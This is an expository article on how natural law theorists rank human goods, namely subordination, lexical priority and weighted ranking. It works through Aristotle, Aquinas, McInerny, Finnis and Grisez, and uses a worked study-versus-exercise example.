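# Three ways to rank goods: subordination to a higher end, lexical priority and weighted ranking

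## What it can mean to call one good higher than another

Philosophers have ranked human goods since antiquity, placing wisdom above pleasure, for instance, or friendship above wealth. Calling one good higher than another can mean different things. In subordination, people should pursue the lower good for the sake of the higher one. In lexical priority, no amount of the lower good makes up for even a small loss of the higher. In weighted ranking, the higher good counts for more, but enough of the lower can still outweigh it.

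The differences matter a good deal in natural law theory, the ethical tradition that descends from Aristotle and the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Natural law theorists hold that morality rests on human nature and flourishing, and that people can know it by reason. They largely agree on what the main human goods are but disagree sharply on whether those goods form a hierarchy.

### Goods, ends and means

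A good is anything worth wanting. It becomes a person's end when they act to get it, and whatever they do or use to get it is a means. An end can be the action itself, as it often is when someone plays a game or reads a novel.

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle sorted ends by why people want them. People choose wealth, flutes and instruments in general only for what they lead to, so these are mere means. Honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues are subordinate ends, which people would choose even if nothing came of them but also choose for the sake of happiness. Happiness is the ultimate end, because people always choose it for itself and never for anything further. Aristotle thought the series of ends had to stop somewhere, because otherwise people would want everything for the sake of something else and desire would be "empty and vain".

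McInerny (2003), in *Hierarchy and Direction for Choice*, tells a mere means from a subordinate end by asking whether people would still pursue it if it were useful for nothing. Hardly anyone would floss if flossing did nothing for the teeth, so flossing is a mere means. People would play golf even if it were useful for nothing, but a golfer may also enter a charity tournament to help needy children. For that day, the practice, the drive to the course and the round itself all serve the children's benefit. Golf is then a subordinate end, because it serves a further end while remaining worth playing for its own sake.

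Natural law theorists use the term "basic goods" for the most general kinds of good that are worth having for themselves and that make up human flourishing. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987) identify these goods by asking "why are you doing that?" until no further reason is needed. For example, a person enters a contest to win the prize. Winning needs a further reason, such as using the prize or showing what one can do, and that reason may need another. Since people do stop deliberating and act, some reasons must need no further reason, and these are the basic goods.

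The lists vary. A representative one in Shea's *Value Comparability in Natural Law Ethics* (2022) includes life and health, knowledge, work and play, the appreciation of beauty, friendship, and religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002) reports that Aquinas mentions life, procreation, knowledge, society and reasonable conduct. It also collects many later lists, only one of which includes pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Nearly all the lists include knowledge and either life or health. The definitions of the three structures will use these two goods, with knowledge as the higher one, because most natural law theorists who accept a hierarchy put the goods of reason at the top.

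### The three structures defined

Let K be the amount of knowledge a plan brings a person and H the amount of health. The pair (K, H) then describes what the person gets from the plan.

**Subordination** is a relation between the goods themselves. H → K means that people pursue health for the sake of knowledge. According to McInerny, the higher good determines whether and how people are to pursue the lower. Aristotle's example is bridle-making, which falls under the art of riding. People make bridles because riders need them, and riders' needs determine what makes a bridle good.

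The arrow alone does not yet rank plans. If health is a mere means to knowledge, the ranking is easy to write down:

(K, H) is at least as good as (K′, H′) exactly when K ≥ K′.

Health matters here only through its effect on K. If health is a subordinate end, it also has worth of its own, so at the least, the plan with more health is better when K = K′. Under subordination, knowledge still governs how a person pursues health, but subordination sets no rate at which the person may trade one for the other.

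**Lexical priority** compares plans on knowledge first and turns to health only to break ties:

(K, H) is better than (K′, H′) exactly when K > K′, or K = K′ and H > H′.

"Lexical" is short for "lexicographical". Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, applies such an order to principles of justice rather than to goods. He explains it by comparison with a dictionary, where the second letter of a word affects its place only among words with the same first letter. With the higher good listed first, (10, 0) ranks above (9.99, 1000). Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, describes a closely related idea called trumping, with the example that no quantity of chocolate-eating could ever equal the use of one's limbs, even of just a little finger. The lower good still has some worth under lexical priority, because more of it is better whenever the higher good is equal.

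**Weighted ranking** gives each plan a total to which both goods contribute, with knowledge contributing more. One such total is

V = 3√K + √H,

and the better plan is the one with the higher V. The square roots make each further unit of a good add less than the one before. A plan that yields (9, 1) scores 9 + 1 = 10, and a plan that yields (4, 16) scores 6 + 4 = 10, so fifteen more units of health exactly make up for five fewer of knowledge. Economists draw a curve through all the points that tie in this way and call it an indifference curve. Rawls borrows the device to show how someone balances two principles, with the slope at each point giving their relative weight there. The weight need not stay constant. Under this formula, a person with equal amounts of both goods would give up about three units of health for one more unit of knowledge, when the units are small. At (9, 1), where health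 is scarce, the rate has fallen to one for one.

### Ten hours of study and exercise

Suppose that a person has ten free hours to divide between study, s, and exercise, e, so that s + e = 10. What the person should do depends on the structure of the ranking and also on how exercise affects study. Take three cases:

- (a) Exercise does not help study at all. Knowledge equals the hours of study and health equals the hours of exercise: K = s and H = e.
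- (b) Exercise helps study, because each hour of it makes every hour of study more productive: K = s(1 + e), and H = e as before.
- (c) Exercise helps study as in (b), but the person has only two plans to choose from. One is four hours of study and six of exercise, the other seven of study and three of exercise. Both give K = 28.

| View of health | Case (a) | Case (b) | Case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
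| Lexically below knowledge | s = 10, e = 0 | s = 5.5, e = 4.5 | Six hours of exercise |
| Mere means to knowledge | s = 10, e = 0 | s = 5.5, e = 4.5 | Indifferent |
| Subordinate end | No exact figure | At least 4.5 hours of exercise | Six hours of exercise |
| Weighted, 3√K + √H | s = 9, e = 1 | About s = 5.1, e = 4.9 | Six hours of exercise |

In case (a), every hour of exercise reduces knowledge by an hour's worth. Anyone who ranks knowledge lexically first therefore never exercises, and neither does anyone who wants health only for what it does for study. The weighted ranker gives up one hour of study to exercise, because nine hours of study and one of exercise score 10, while ten hours of study score 3√10, or about 9.49.

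In case (b), the advice changes even though everyone's values stay the same. Since e = 10 − s, knowledge is now s(11 − s), which is greatest at s = 5.5, where it reaches 30.25. Ten hours of study without exercise would yield only 10. So even a person who cares only about knowledge exercises for 4.5 of the ten hours. The weighted ranker exercises for about 4.9 hours, accepting slightly less knowledge (about 30.1) for better health.

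The entries for the subordinate end are less definite. In case (a), health is still worth wanting for itself, so the relation H → K does not imply that the person should study for all ten hours, but it does not imply any other number either. The case is also artificial, since nobody studies for long without some health. In case (b), more exercise brings more of both goods up to 4.5 hours, so anyone who values both will exercise at least that much. The relation H → K does not settle how much more they should exercise, if at all.

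Case (c) separates two views that agree in (a) and (b). The plans tie on knowledge, so the lexical ranker picks the healthier one. Someone who treats health as a subordinate end also picks it, because health is still worth having for its own sake. Someone who treats health as a mere means has no reason to prefer either plan.

Different structures can produce the same choices. An observer of cases (a) and (b) could not tell whether the person ranked health lexically second or saw no worth in it. Case (c) would settle that, but if the person chose more exercise, it would not show whether they were breaking a tie, pursuing a subordinate end or adding up a weighted total. More cases would help, especially ones that offer a lot of health for a little knowledge, but they may still not reveal the person's reasons. A person can exercise to study better, because health is good in itself, or for both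 reasons, and may spend the same amount of time on it in each case.

In *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence*, Koons distinguishes the claim that numbers can represent the values of a person's options from the claim that those numbers make the person's choices rational. Rawls makes a similar concession to the philosophers he calls intuitionists, who balance several principles by judgment alone. He grants that a curve or a function may accurately describe their balancing even if no further standard explains the weights. A formula that fits someone's choices is therefore weak evidence about which structure that person accepts.

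### Incommensurable and incomparable goods

Shea divides contemporary natural law theorists into two camps. Those he calls classical, including Henry Veatch, Alasdair MacIntyre, David Oderberg and Edward Feser, typically hold that the basic goods form an objective hierarchy, which mirrors a hierarchy among the powers of human nature. Followers of Aquinas who take this view are the traditional Thomists. The other camp consists of new natural law theorists, including Germain Grisez, John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Robert George, who with others developed their theory from the 1960s onwards. They deny that the basic goods form any objective hierarchy of value.

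The two sides argued for years over whether the basic goods are "incommensurable", and Shea shows that their dispute over the word obscured a good deal of agreement. He follows Chang in distinguishing incommensurability from incomparability. Values are incommensurable when no single scale of units measures them all, and incomparable when none is better than, worse than or equal to another. Incommensurable values can still be comparable, since a person can rank things first, second and third without any unit for the distance between them.

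Chang traces the notion of incommensurability to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is plainly longer all the same. (The analogy is imperfect, as she notes that the real numbers do put both lengths on one scale.)

On Shea's account, traditional Thomists and new natural law theorists agree that the basic goods are incommensurable. Both accept that each good is worth having for itself, that none reduces to another or to some deeper good, and that none contains a greater quantity of goodness than the rest. But traditional Thomists hold that the goods are comparable, while new natural law theorists deny this, both for kinds of good, such as knowledge and friendship, and for particular instances, such as this board game and that workout. Koons cites an even stronger view from Finnis, that a holiday at the beach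 and a holiday in the mountains are incommensurable because each has some appeal that the other lacks.

The wording of the debate made this hard to see. George's "incommensurability thesis" is that there is no objective standard for weighing basic goods against one another, which in Shea's terms is a claim of incomparability. McInerny, a Thomist critic of George, accepts that the basic goods do not belong to a single kind that could serve as their common measure, but argues that they are still ordered. Usage remains unsettled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to the same cases that Shea calls incomparable.

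The disagreement is also narrower because new natural law theorists accept some rankings of goods. McInerny reports that George accepts that instrumental goods rank below goods worth having for themselves, and that a fuller realisation of a good is preferable to a meagre one. New natural law theorists also allow people to rank basic goods on grounds other than intrinsic value. Koons lists four: a person's feelings, prior commitments, a moral norm that forbids one of the options, and the dependence of one good on another. A scholar may reasonably put truth before everything else, but for Finnis this ranking reflects the scholar's choice of life and implies nothing about whether truth is worth more than friendship.

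Here too, people can agree on what to do and disagree about why. Shea imagines someone with a sudden, life-threatening illness who must choose between going to dinner with a friend and going to a hospital. Everyone would say the hospital. For Shea, this is because life and health matter more in that situation than one evening of friendship. A new natural law theorist can answer that future friendship depends on survival, which gives the person a reason to save their life without showing that life is the better good. That answer seems adequate for the hospital case. In another of Shea's examples, making up with a former best friend adds more to a person's life than reading the day's news. The answer seems less adequate there because neither good depends on the other.

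The camps also disagree about Aquinas. Many commentators think his moral philosophy rests on his account of perfect happiness, which he says consists in the vision of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy* argues that his ethics can stand without that theological claim.

The claim that basic goods are comparable leaves open how they are ordered. Shea mentions several possibilities, including a ranked list, an order of higher and lower values, and an order in which people pursue one good for the sake of another, but he deliberately chooses none. He rules out the idea that any good takes priority in all circumstances, which is in tension with strict lexical priority. A weighted ranking is hard to reconcile with incommensurability because it fixes how much health makes up for a given loss of knowledge. However, an indifference curve can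 record such trade-offs without implying that both goods consist of a common substance.

It is therefore an open question which structure Aquinas and the traditional Thomists hold, and the answer has to come from their texts and arguments. A second, mathematical question is which of the three structures a utility function or a reward can express. A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. A reward is the number, or list of numbers, that developers train a learning system to maximize. A third, practical question is which structure suits the objectives that people give to artificial agents.

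## Subordination: lower goods pursued for the sake of higher ones

Some crafts and professions serve others, and the people who use a product often know best what it should be like. Aristotle and Aquinas thought that the goods of a human life are ordered in a similar way. If they were right, people can rank one good above another by asking what each is for, without measuring both in a common unit.

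### Aristotle's order of ends

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that bridle-making serves riding, and that riding, like every other military activity, serves the commander's strategy. He concludes that the end of the master art is always more desirable than the ends of the arts beneath it, because people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one. This holds whether an end is a product, such as a bridle, or an activity, such as riding.

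For Aristotle, whoever practises the master art directs the other arts. He gives politics this highest place because it determines which sciences a city needs, who should learn each one and to what level. Strategy and rhetoric both come under politics, so he thinks its end must include theirs.

When Aristotle turns from crafts to whole lives, he treats mere means, subordinate ends and the ultimate end as differing in their degree of finality. Subordinate ends, such as wisdom and sight, are more final than mere means, and happiness, the ultimate end, is the most final.

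Aristotle adds that happiness is self-sufficient, meaning that on its own it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. It cannot be one good among many, because then the smallest additional good would improve on it. This is consistent with two very different views. Happiness may already contain every good worth having, so that nothing can improve on it, or it may be a single supreme activity, such as contemplation, that the other goods lead to.

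It is also unclear why there should be only one ultimate end. Suppose people make bridles for the sake of riding and flutes for the sake of music, and want riding and music only for their own sake. Each series of ends then stops, as Aristotle requires, but the two stop in different places. It is a fallacy to infer that all series stop in the same place because each one stops somewhere, and many readers have found this fallacy in Aristotle.

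Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, defends Aristotle. Finnis reads the opening argument as a conditional claim that if people want all their other ends for the sake of some one end, that end is the highest good. On this reading, Aristotle supports the condition later, through the meaning of *eudaimonia*, the Greek word translated as happiness. In Book I it means only a fully satisfactory life, whatever that life contains. Someone who seeks honour or understanding for its own sake also hopes to live a satisfactory life through it, so everyone shares that one end.

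This saves the argument, but its conclusion is then much weaker than the one Aquinas tried to establish. If happiness is whatever makes a life fully satisfactory, then friendship and knowledge are both pursued for the sake of happiness, but neither has to be pursued for the sake of the other.

### Aquinas on the ultimate end

In his commentary on the *Ethics*, Aquinas distinguishes the order of parts to one another, as in a house, from the order of things to an end. He thinks the second matters more because it explains the first. The parts of an army, for example, are ordered to one another because the whole army serves its commander. McInerny applies this to human goods, which he thinks are ordered among themselves only because they are all ordered to the ultimate end.

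Aquinas argues for an ultimate end in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition). Someone who wants to sail abroad, for instance, reasons back from the voyage to the ship and from the ship to the timber. The voyage comes first in the order of intention, and the timber comes first in the order of execution. Aquinas argues that each order needs a first member, because without an ultimate end nobody would desire anything, and without a first step nobody would begin to act and deliberation would never stop. He limits the argument to ends that depend on one another essentially, so that removing the first removes the rest. He allows that a series of ends that merely happen to follow one another could go on for ever.

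He then argues that nobody can have two ultimate ends at once. His main argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone desires their own fulfilment.
2. So what a person wants as an ultimate end is a good that would fulfil them completely.
3. A good that fulfils someone completely leaves nothing else for them to desire.
4. If the person needed a second good as well, the first would not fulfil them completely.
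5. So nobody can want two separate goods as ultimate ends at the same time.

The conclusion still allows a person to have several ends that are worth wanting for themselves, as long as those ends stand in an order. Aquinas knew from Augustine that some people had placed the ultimate end in pleasure, repose, the gifts of nature, and virtue together, and he replies that they regarded the four as one perfect good. He also cites the Gospel's statement that no one can serve two masters, but adds that it applies to masters "not ordained to one another".

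In the ninth lecture of his commentary on the *Ethics*, Aquinas also argues that human beings have one ultimate end because human nature is one. Finnis accepts the premise, but holds that people learn what human nature is by finding out what human beings can do and which goods fulfil those capacities. Because there are many such goods, he concludes that the unity of human nature is complex and that its ultimate end must be complex too.

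Aquinas argues that people want everything they want for the sake of the ultimate end. In his view, whatever a person wants, they want as something good. If it is not their complete good, they must want it as tending towards their complete good, because "the beginning of anything is always ordained to its completion". He also compares the ultimate end to the first mover in a series of moving things, without which nothing later in the series would move.

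Aquinas considers three obvious counterexamples. People joke and play for no serious purpose, they study theoretical sciences for their own sake, and most of the time they are not thinking about the ultimate end at all. He replies that play has no external end but aims at the player's own good, as pleasure or relaxation, and that the player's complete good is the ultimate end. Likewise, a scientist wants knowledge as a good included in the complete good. He also says that the original intention stays in force when people think about other things, just as someone walking along a road need not think of the destination at every step.

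The claim that people want everything for the sake of an ultimate end is more convincing when that end is left indefinite. Aquinas says that all people want fulfilment but look for it in different things, some in riches and some in pleasure. It is fairly easy to accept that people want everything for the sake of fulfilment, whatever that turns out to be, but this is equally true of a miser and a monk, and it gives no reason to rank one good above another. The hierarchy depends on Aquinas's further claim that human beings find fulfilment only in knowing and loving God.

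Aquinas describes how other goods serve the contemplation of truth in Book III, chapter 37, of the *Summa contra Gentiles*. Contemplation requires a healthy body, and the crafts supply what the body needs. It also requires calm, which people gain through prudence and the moral virtues, and freedom from outside disturbance, which civil government protects. He concludes that all human occupations seem to serve those who contemplate the truth.

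Aquinas gives a shorter version in a later part of the *Summa Theologica* (II-II, question 152), where he defends lifelong virginity. He says that external goods serve the body, bodily goods serve the soul, and the goods of the active life serve those of the contemplative life. He concludes that people should use external goods to the extent that the body needs them, and that the same holds for each higher level. These two passages are the best evidence for reading the lower goods as mere tools, because they mention only what each good does for the one above it.

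### How a higher good governs a lower one

McInerny begins his account of how lower goods relate to higher ones with an idea from the Aristotle scholar Richard Kraut, that "for the sake of" names an asymmetrical causal relation. Bridle-making helps bring about riding, so riding is more desirable. The relation holds when someone does one thing in order to bring about another, so people don't study for the sake of tired eyes, even though long study causes them.

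The higher activity also sets the standard for the lower one. Aquinas's example is the rider, who tells the bridle-maker how to make the bridle. This is the basis for McInerny's rule that the higher good determines both whether and how people should pursue the lower one.

McInerny notes that Aquinas makes an exception for theoretical knowledge. Political authorities may decide whether anyone in the city studies geometry, and whether a particular person does, but they have no say in how geometers draw conclusions from premises, because that depends on the subject matter of geometry. McInerny holds that in practical matters the higher good still generally governs both whether a lower good is pursued and how.

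The exception may apply more widely than he allows. A parent's duties can determine whether there is time for chess this evening, but not what counts as a good move. Friendship and art also have standards of their own. A higher good may therefore often determine when people pursue a lower one and how much of their lives they give to it, without changing its internal standards.

McInerny also makes the stronger claim that a lower good's character depends on its place in the order. His example is the film *The Perfect Storm*, in which a fishing crew head into a great storm for the sake of their catch and die. Their daring is impressive, but without prudence it is recklessness, not courage. The claim works well for virtues, since courage plausibly includes good judgment about risk, but less well for other goods. A man who neglects his children to finish a proof has acted badly, but he has still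 learned something true.

The order is supposed to give people reasons for choosing. According to McInerny, a choice between two goods worth having for themselves is not arbitrary only if one of them is a necessary or expedient means to another, more valuable good. But in Shea's example of choosing between making up with a former best friend and reading the day's news, the choice does not seem arbitrary, even though neither option is a means to the other. McInerny could reply that both contribute to some higher good and that reconciliation contributes more, but he would then have to say which good that is and how to tell.

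A further difficulty is that goods sometimes seem to serve each other. On any Thomist view, says McInerny, family life is for the sake of philosophical wisdom. But a professional philosopher also does philosophy to support a family. He answers that the word "philosophy" covers two things here, a job and the pursuit of truth:

philosophy as a job → family life → philosophy as the pursuit of truth

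There is no circle, because the series starts and ends with different things. This solves the logical problem. It does not show which good is higher, because the same device can produce the opposite ranking. Someone could divide family life instead, into the upbringing that prepares children to think and the love between members of a family:

family life as upbringing → philosophy → family life as love

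On this second ordering, people seek wisdom so that they can love one another well. The arrows give no reason to prefer one series over the other. Aquinas's distinction between essential and accidental order helps a little, since earning a salary is plainly accidental to philosophy. But a critic would dispute that family life is essentially for the sake of wisdom. McInerny's ranking therefore depends on his account of the ultimate end, which for him is God, and on his view that contemplation is the nearest thing to that end in this life.

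### Four readings of "for the sake of"

Writers on this subject use "for the sake of" in at least four ways, and some of their disagreements come from switching between them.

| Reading | How the lower good serves the higher | Example | If the higher good were out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mere means | Helps to bring it about | Flossing for healthy teeth | No reason to pursue the lower good |
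| Subordinate end | Helps to bring it about | Golf for a charity | The lower good is still worth pursuing |
| Part of a whole | Helps to make it up | Friendship in a happy life | Still worth pursuing, in a life that lacks something |
| Share in a higher perfection | Resembles it imperfectly and becomes better through it | Friendship and the love of God | Still worth pursuing, in a less perfect form |

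McInerny defends the reading on which lower goods are subordinate ends, which he describes as ultimate in a qualified sense.

In *Integral Humanism* (1936), the French Thomist Jacques Maritain called such goods "infravalent" ends, meaning real ends that rank below the ultimate end. He was thinking mainly of the common good of civil society, which he considered an end in its own right and the highest in its own order, but lower than eternal life. He contrasted this view with the medieval tendency to treat civil power as an instrument of the sacred. The term is useful because it separates two easily confused questions: whether something is an end at all, and where it ranks among ends.

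J. L. Ackrill argued in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia* (1974) that one thing can be for the sake of another by being part of it. People putt as part of playing golf, and may play golf as part of a good holiday. In the same way, friendship and knowledge are for the sake of happiness because a happy life consists of such things. This "inclusive" reading explains why nothing improves on happiness, and it fits Aquinas's remark that the complete good includes the scientist's good.

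Finnis holds a version of subordination. He observes that however good an achievement is, a person can still ask whether a life that includes it is fully satisfactory. The question shows that no single good is enough. It also gives people a second reason to want each good, as part of the satisfactory life they hope for.

McInerny objects that the inclusive reading makes nonsense of the phrase "for the sake of". Putting is part of playing golf, so nobody putts for the sake of golf in that sense. A golfer who holes out in two putts on the seventeenth does so for the sake of something further, such as playing the eighteenth or finishing with a low score. McInerny thinks the phrase has meaning only when one thing helps to bring about another, distinct thing and takes its standard from it.

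This seems too strict. A composer may write a slow passage for the sake of the symphony, and the symphony as a whole determines how long the passage should last, even though the passage is part of it. McInerny is more convincing when he objects that the inclusive reading makes happiness a mere collection, since a list of goods lacks the design that a symphony has. Anyone who says that knowledge, friendship and play are parts of happiness still has to explain what determines their proportions. Finnis gives that role to practical reasonableness, the good of choosing well, which keeps a person from suppressing any basic good or emphasising one arbitrarily. This rules out some lives but, as he intends, leaves a great many arrangements open.

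On the remaining reading, the lower good is an imperfect likeness of the higher and need not cause it or form part of it. Aquinas says in his commentary that things are good only by resembling and participating in the highest good, so people in some way desire the highest good whenever they desire anything.

In *Truthfulness, the Common Good, and the Hierarchy of Goods*, White develops this idea through four kinds of love: of oneself, of friends, of justice in one's society, and of God. Each is directed at a wider good than the one before and improves the narrower loves. A person who has friends wants to live with them, not just to stay alive, which White thinks is a better way of loving oneself. A person who cares about justice to strangers becomes a better friend. White says friendship has an "inner teleology", meaning its own direction of growth, which only the love of God completes.

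In *Hierarchies of basic goods and sins according to Aquinas' natural law theory*, Gui (2022) doubts that this is Aquinas's view. Aquinas never says that friendship perfects self-love or that justice perfects friendship, and he thinks that charity, the love of God, can transform any good directly. Gui explains the relation using Aristotle's distinction between matter and form. The matter of an act is roughly what the person does, and its form is what makes it the kind of act it is.

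By the standard of human reason, people should eat in a way that neither harms their health nor clouds their thinking. Someone who fasts out of love for God restrains the same appetite, but for a further end and by a stricter standard. Similarly, a brave act done for the love of God is materially an act of courage and formally an act of charity.

Gui finds two hierarchies of goods in Aquinas. One ranks goods by how fully they share in the divine good, with charity first, then knowledge, then the other goods. The other ranks them by the human powers they fulfil, with knowledge first, then social life, then survival and reproduction.

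Gui's criticism has some force, since White claims Aquinas's authority while using "common good" more broadly, by his own account, than Aquinas did. In either version, the idea of sharing in a higher perfection also depends on the metaphysical claim that the goodness of ordinary things is a likeness of God's. Readers who reject that claim can still agree with White that a wider love often deepens a narrower one. But people have also neglected their friends and families for the sake of justice or religion. White would presumably say that their love of the higher good was defective.

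### The charge that earthly goods become instruments

In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez (1983), one of the founders of new natural law theory, attacks the view that life in this world is only a means of reaching heaven. He traces the view to a common reading of Augustine, on which people should enjoy God alone and use everything else. He grants that perhaps no orthodox Christian ever held the view without qualification, but he thinks much theology and popular piety came close.

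He blames the view for several harms. It made life in a cloister seem the way to holiness and life in the world a risky compromise. It turned ordinary goods into temptations, because people might settle for them. It also undermined the reasons for ordinary morality. Caring for the sick or raising children does not clearly bring about the vision of God, so if that vision is the only real end, such acts seem to matter only because God commands them. Moral rules then look like an arbitrary test that people must pass to be rewarded with heaven.

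*Christian Moral Principles* illustrates the underlying mistake with a childhood memory. When Grisez's parents first gave him a kite, he tore off the wrapping and was left with only the sticks, because he had taken part of the kite for a mere means of packing it. In his view, what people do in this life will likewise form part of eternal life.

Grisez (2001), in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, objects that Aquinas places ultimate happiness in a single human good, the knowledge of God. Friends and the resurrection of the body then contribute to the well-being of the blessed but are not essential to their happiness. Grisez thinks Aquinas cannot consistently allow even this contribution, because if the vision of God leaves nothing to desire, those who enjoy it have no reason to want friends or bodies.

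Defenders of subordination have a good answer to the general charge. Aquinas says that people play for the good of the player and study science as a good for the person who studies it, a description that doesn't fit a mere tool. McInerny says that people want the lower goods for their own sake and that usefulness for higher goods is only one aspect of them. White says that someone who discovers that only God can satisfy the human heart comes to appreciate friends and fellow citizens more. Gui concedes more to Grisez, agreeing that for Aquinas the human virtues ultimately serve the good of the afterlife, but adds that Grisez ignored how lower goods share in the higher.

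Grisez's remark about causes is harder to answer, at least for McInerny. If "for the sake of" always means that one thing helps to bring another about, then golf and family life must help to bring about the vision of God, which Aquinas regarded as a divine gift beyond any creature's natural powers. McInerny says that family life gives people the moral and intellectual education that religion requires, but this kind of answer covers only some goods. He describes the top of the hierarchy differently, saying that God takes up and perfects the happiness people seek in natural goods. This is much closer to White's idea of sharing in a higher perfection than to making bridles for riders.

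Finnis, who sides with Grisez, ends up using similar language. He denies that good works are instruments for reaching an external reward. He compares them to the years of study and discipline that enable an orchestra to perform a symphony really well, and contrasts this with a beach holiday that rewards long hours at work. The players' skill is part of the performance, whereas the holiday need not include anything from the work that earned it.

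So both sides can agree that earthly goods share in the ultimate end, but they still disagree about what that end is. For McInerny it is God, and the place of every other good depends on that. For Finnis it is the fulfilment of human beings in many goods together, and he argues that Aquinas partly admits this. Aquinas says that happiness perfect in every respect includes friends and the well-being of the body, and that prudence and justice will still have a place in heaven. Grisez considers these statements inconsistent with the rest of Aquinas's theory, while Finnis considers them the better part of it.

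Grisez also denies that everyone has a single ultimate end. One of his examples is Joe, an eleven-year-old who hopes to go to heaven and plays baseball for fun but has never thought to connect the two. A politician cares about both adulterous pleasure and power, and gives up the pleasure only when exposure forces him to choose. A devout woman decides to live with a married man while keeping her faith and hoping to repent one day. Faithful Christians also deliberately commit minor sins, which they cannot be committing for God's sake.

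Joe's case is the most damaging. The comparison with a walker does not answer it, because the walker once decided on a destination and Joe never decided to play baseball for the sake of heaven. A Thomist could say that Joe wants fulfilment in general and plays because playing is a small part of it. Grisez anticipates this reply and argues that Aquinas means something more definite. In the same article, Aquinas gives the pleasure of a glutton's belly as an example of an ultimate end, and he concludes that a particular person's will must settle on one end. Grisez seems to be right about the wording of the article, but Aquinas's claim is probably false as a description of how people live.

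People may still live better if their ends form such an order. Grisez himself recommends something like this. He thinks a person can organise a whole life around harmony with God, which would then be the "single ultimate end intended in every choice". He denies that this makes religion more valuable than the other basic goods, but thinks religion can unify a life because it is the only basic good that could be at stake in every choice and because God also guides people towards the other goods. On this view, Joe could play baseball both for the sake of harmony with God and because baseball is good. If that does not reduce baseball to an instrument, it is hard to see why subordination as a Thomist describes it must do so.

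### Whether a good can be an end and still have a ruler

Pursuing a good "for its own sake" can suggest that a person has reason to want it even if it leads to nothing else, or that nothing else limits when, how or how much the person should pursue it. Only the first makes the good an end, so a good can be an end and still be subordinate to a higher one. McInerny's golfer at the charity tournament enjoys the round for itself, but plays on the date that suits the charity and stays on the course in the rain for the charity's sake.

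The case is harder when the higher good alone determines how much of the lower one people pursue. In the earlier example of ten free hours, someone who cared only about knowledge still exercised for four and a half of them, because that amount made study most productive. If another person says that health is worth having for itself, yet always exercises exactly as much as is best for study, that belief makes no difference to how they divide their time. Aquinas's rule that people should use external goods as far as the body needs them, and so on up the list, comes close to this if they apply it strictly.

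A defender of subordinate ends therefore has to say when the lower good's own worth makes a difference. It can do so in ties, such as the earlier choice between two plans that yield equal knowledge. McInerny suggests another case when he says that family life has its own requirements, such as honouring one's parents, and that religious duties, though more important, do not cancel them.

Regret is a further sign that a lower good is valued for more than its usefulness to a higher one. People don't miss floss once their teeth are clean. But when Aquinas defends people who give up possessions to contemplate the truth, he describes them as going without things that it would otherwise be good for them to have. On his view, they act reasonably but still lose something.

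## Lexical priority: no amount of the lower good makes up for the higher

People who give up their property to contemplate the truth may miss the property and still believe that no amount of it would have been worth as much to them as the truth. If they would say this about even the smallest gain in truth, they rank truth lexically above property. Lexical priority sounds extreme when applied to everyday goods. It is more plausible when the higher good seems to belong to another order, and some of the boldest claims of lexical priority concern God and the soul.

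### Grace, nature and sin

In Catholic theology, grace is a gift through which a person shares in God's life. Aquinas asks whether making a sinner righteous through grace is God's greatest work. One objection is that this benefits a single person, while creation benefits the whole universe. Aquinas replies that the good of the universe is greater than the good of one person if both are of the same kind, but that the good of grace in one person "is greater than the good of nature in the whole universe" (in the translation on New Advent).

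This passage is the best evidence that Aquinas accepted some form of lexical priority, because it ranks one person's grace above all the natural good there is. His reason is that grace leads to an eternal share in God's life, whereas the goods of nature are changeable. That reason would apply however large the universe was.

However, Aquinas is comparing God's works here, and he gives no rule for human choices. He also uses "great" in several senses. Creation is the greatest work in how it was done, because God made the world from nothing. The glory of heaven is a greater gift than the grace given to a sinner, but that grace is greater in proportion to what the recipient deserves. The condition about goods of the same kind matters too, because knowledge and health, as people ordinarily pursue them, are both natural goods.

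A second text concerns wrongs. Catholics distinguish mortal sins, which cut a person off from God, from venial sins, which do not. In the article *Whether a venial sin can become mortal*, Aquinas says that all the venial sins in the world could not incur a debt of punishment equal to that of one mortal sin. Mortal sin deserves eternal punishment and the loss of the sight of God, while venial sin deserves only temporary punishment. He allows, however, that the pain of fire may be comparable in the two cases. He also accepts that many venial sins can lead a person to commit a mortal one, though they do not add up to one.

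The gap between the punishments reflects how each sin affects a person's ends. In question 87 of the same part of the *Summa*, Aquinas says that sin is infinite as a turning away from God and finite as a turning towards created goods. *The Theology of Venial Sin* explains that a venial sin is a disorder about means in someone who is still directed to the ultimate end. Similarly, a traveller can dawdle many times without giving up the journey. This apparently lexical gap therefore rests on subordination, because no number of faults about means amounts to abandoning the end.

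In his order of charity, Aquinas ranks loves, saying that people should love God more than themselves, their own souls more than their neighbours, and their neighbours' souls more than their own bodies. If the last comparison were a lexical ranking of goods, people would have to risk their bodies whenever doing so helped a neighbour's soul even slightly. Aquinas says that charity does not require this unless they have a particular obligation, although doing it freely belongs to the perfection of charity.

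Aquinas is stricter about sin, and says that nobody should commit any sin, even to free a neighbour from sin. This rule looks lexical, but it limits what people may do, whatever the total amount of spiritual good. It cannot rest on the superiority of grace to nature, because the spiritual good of both the person acting and the neighbour is at stake. If people chose by the total amount of spiritual good, they would even have to commit one small sin to prevent many large ones.

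The most extreme statement comes from John Henry Newman, a convert from Anglicanism who later became a cardinal. His lecture *The Social State of Catholic Countries* (1850) answered the objection that Catholic countries lagged behind Protestant ones. He said that the Church would think it better for the sun and moon to fall, and for millions to starve in agony, than for one soul to commit a single venial sin, such as telling a harmless lie or stealing a farthing.

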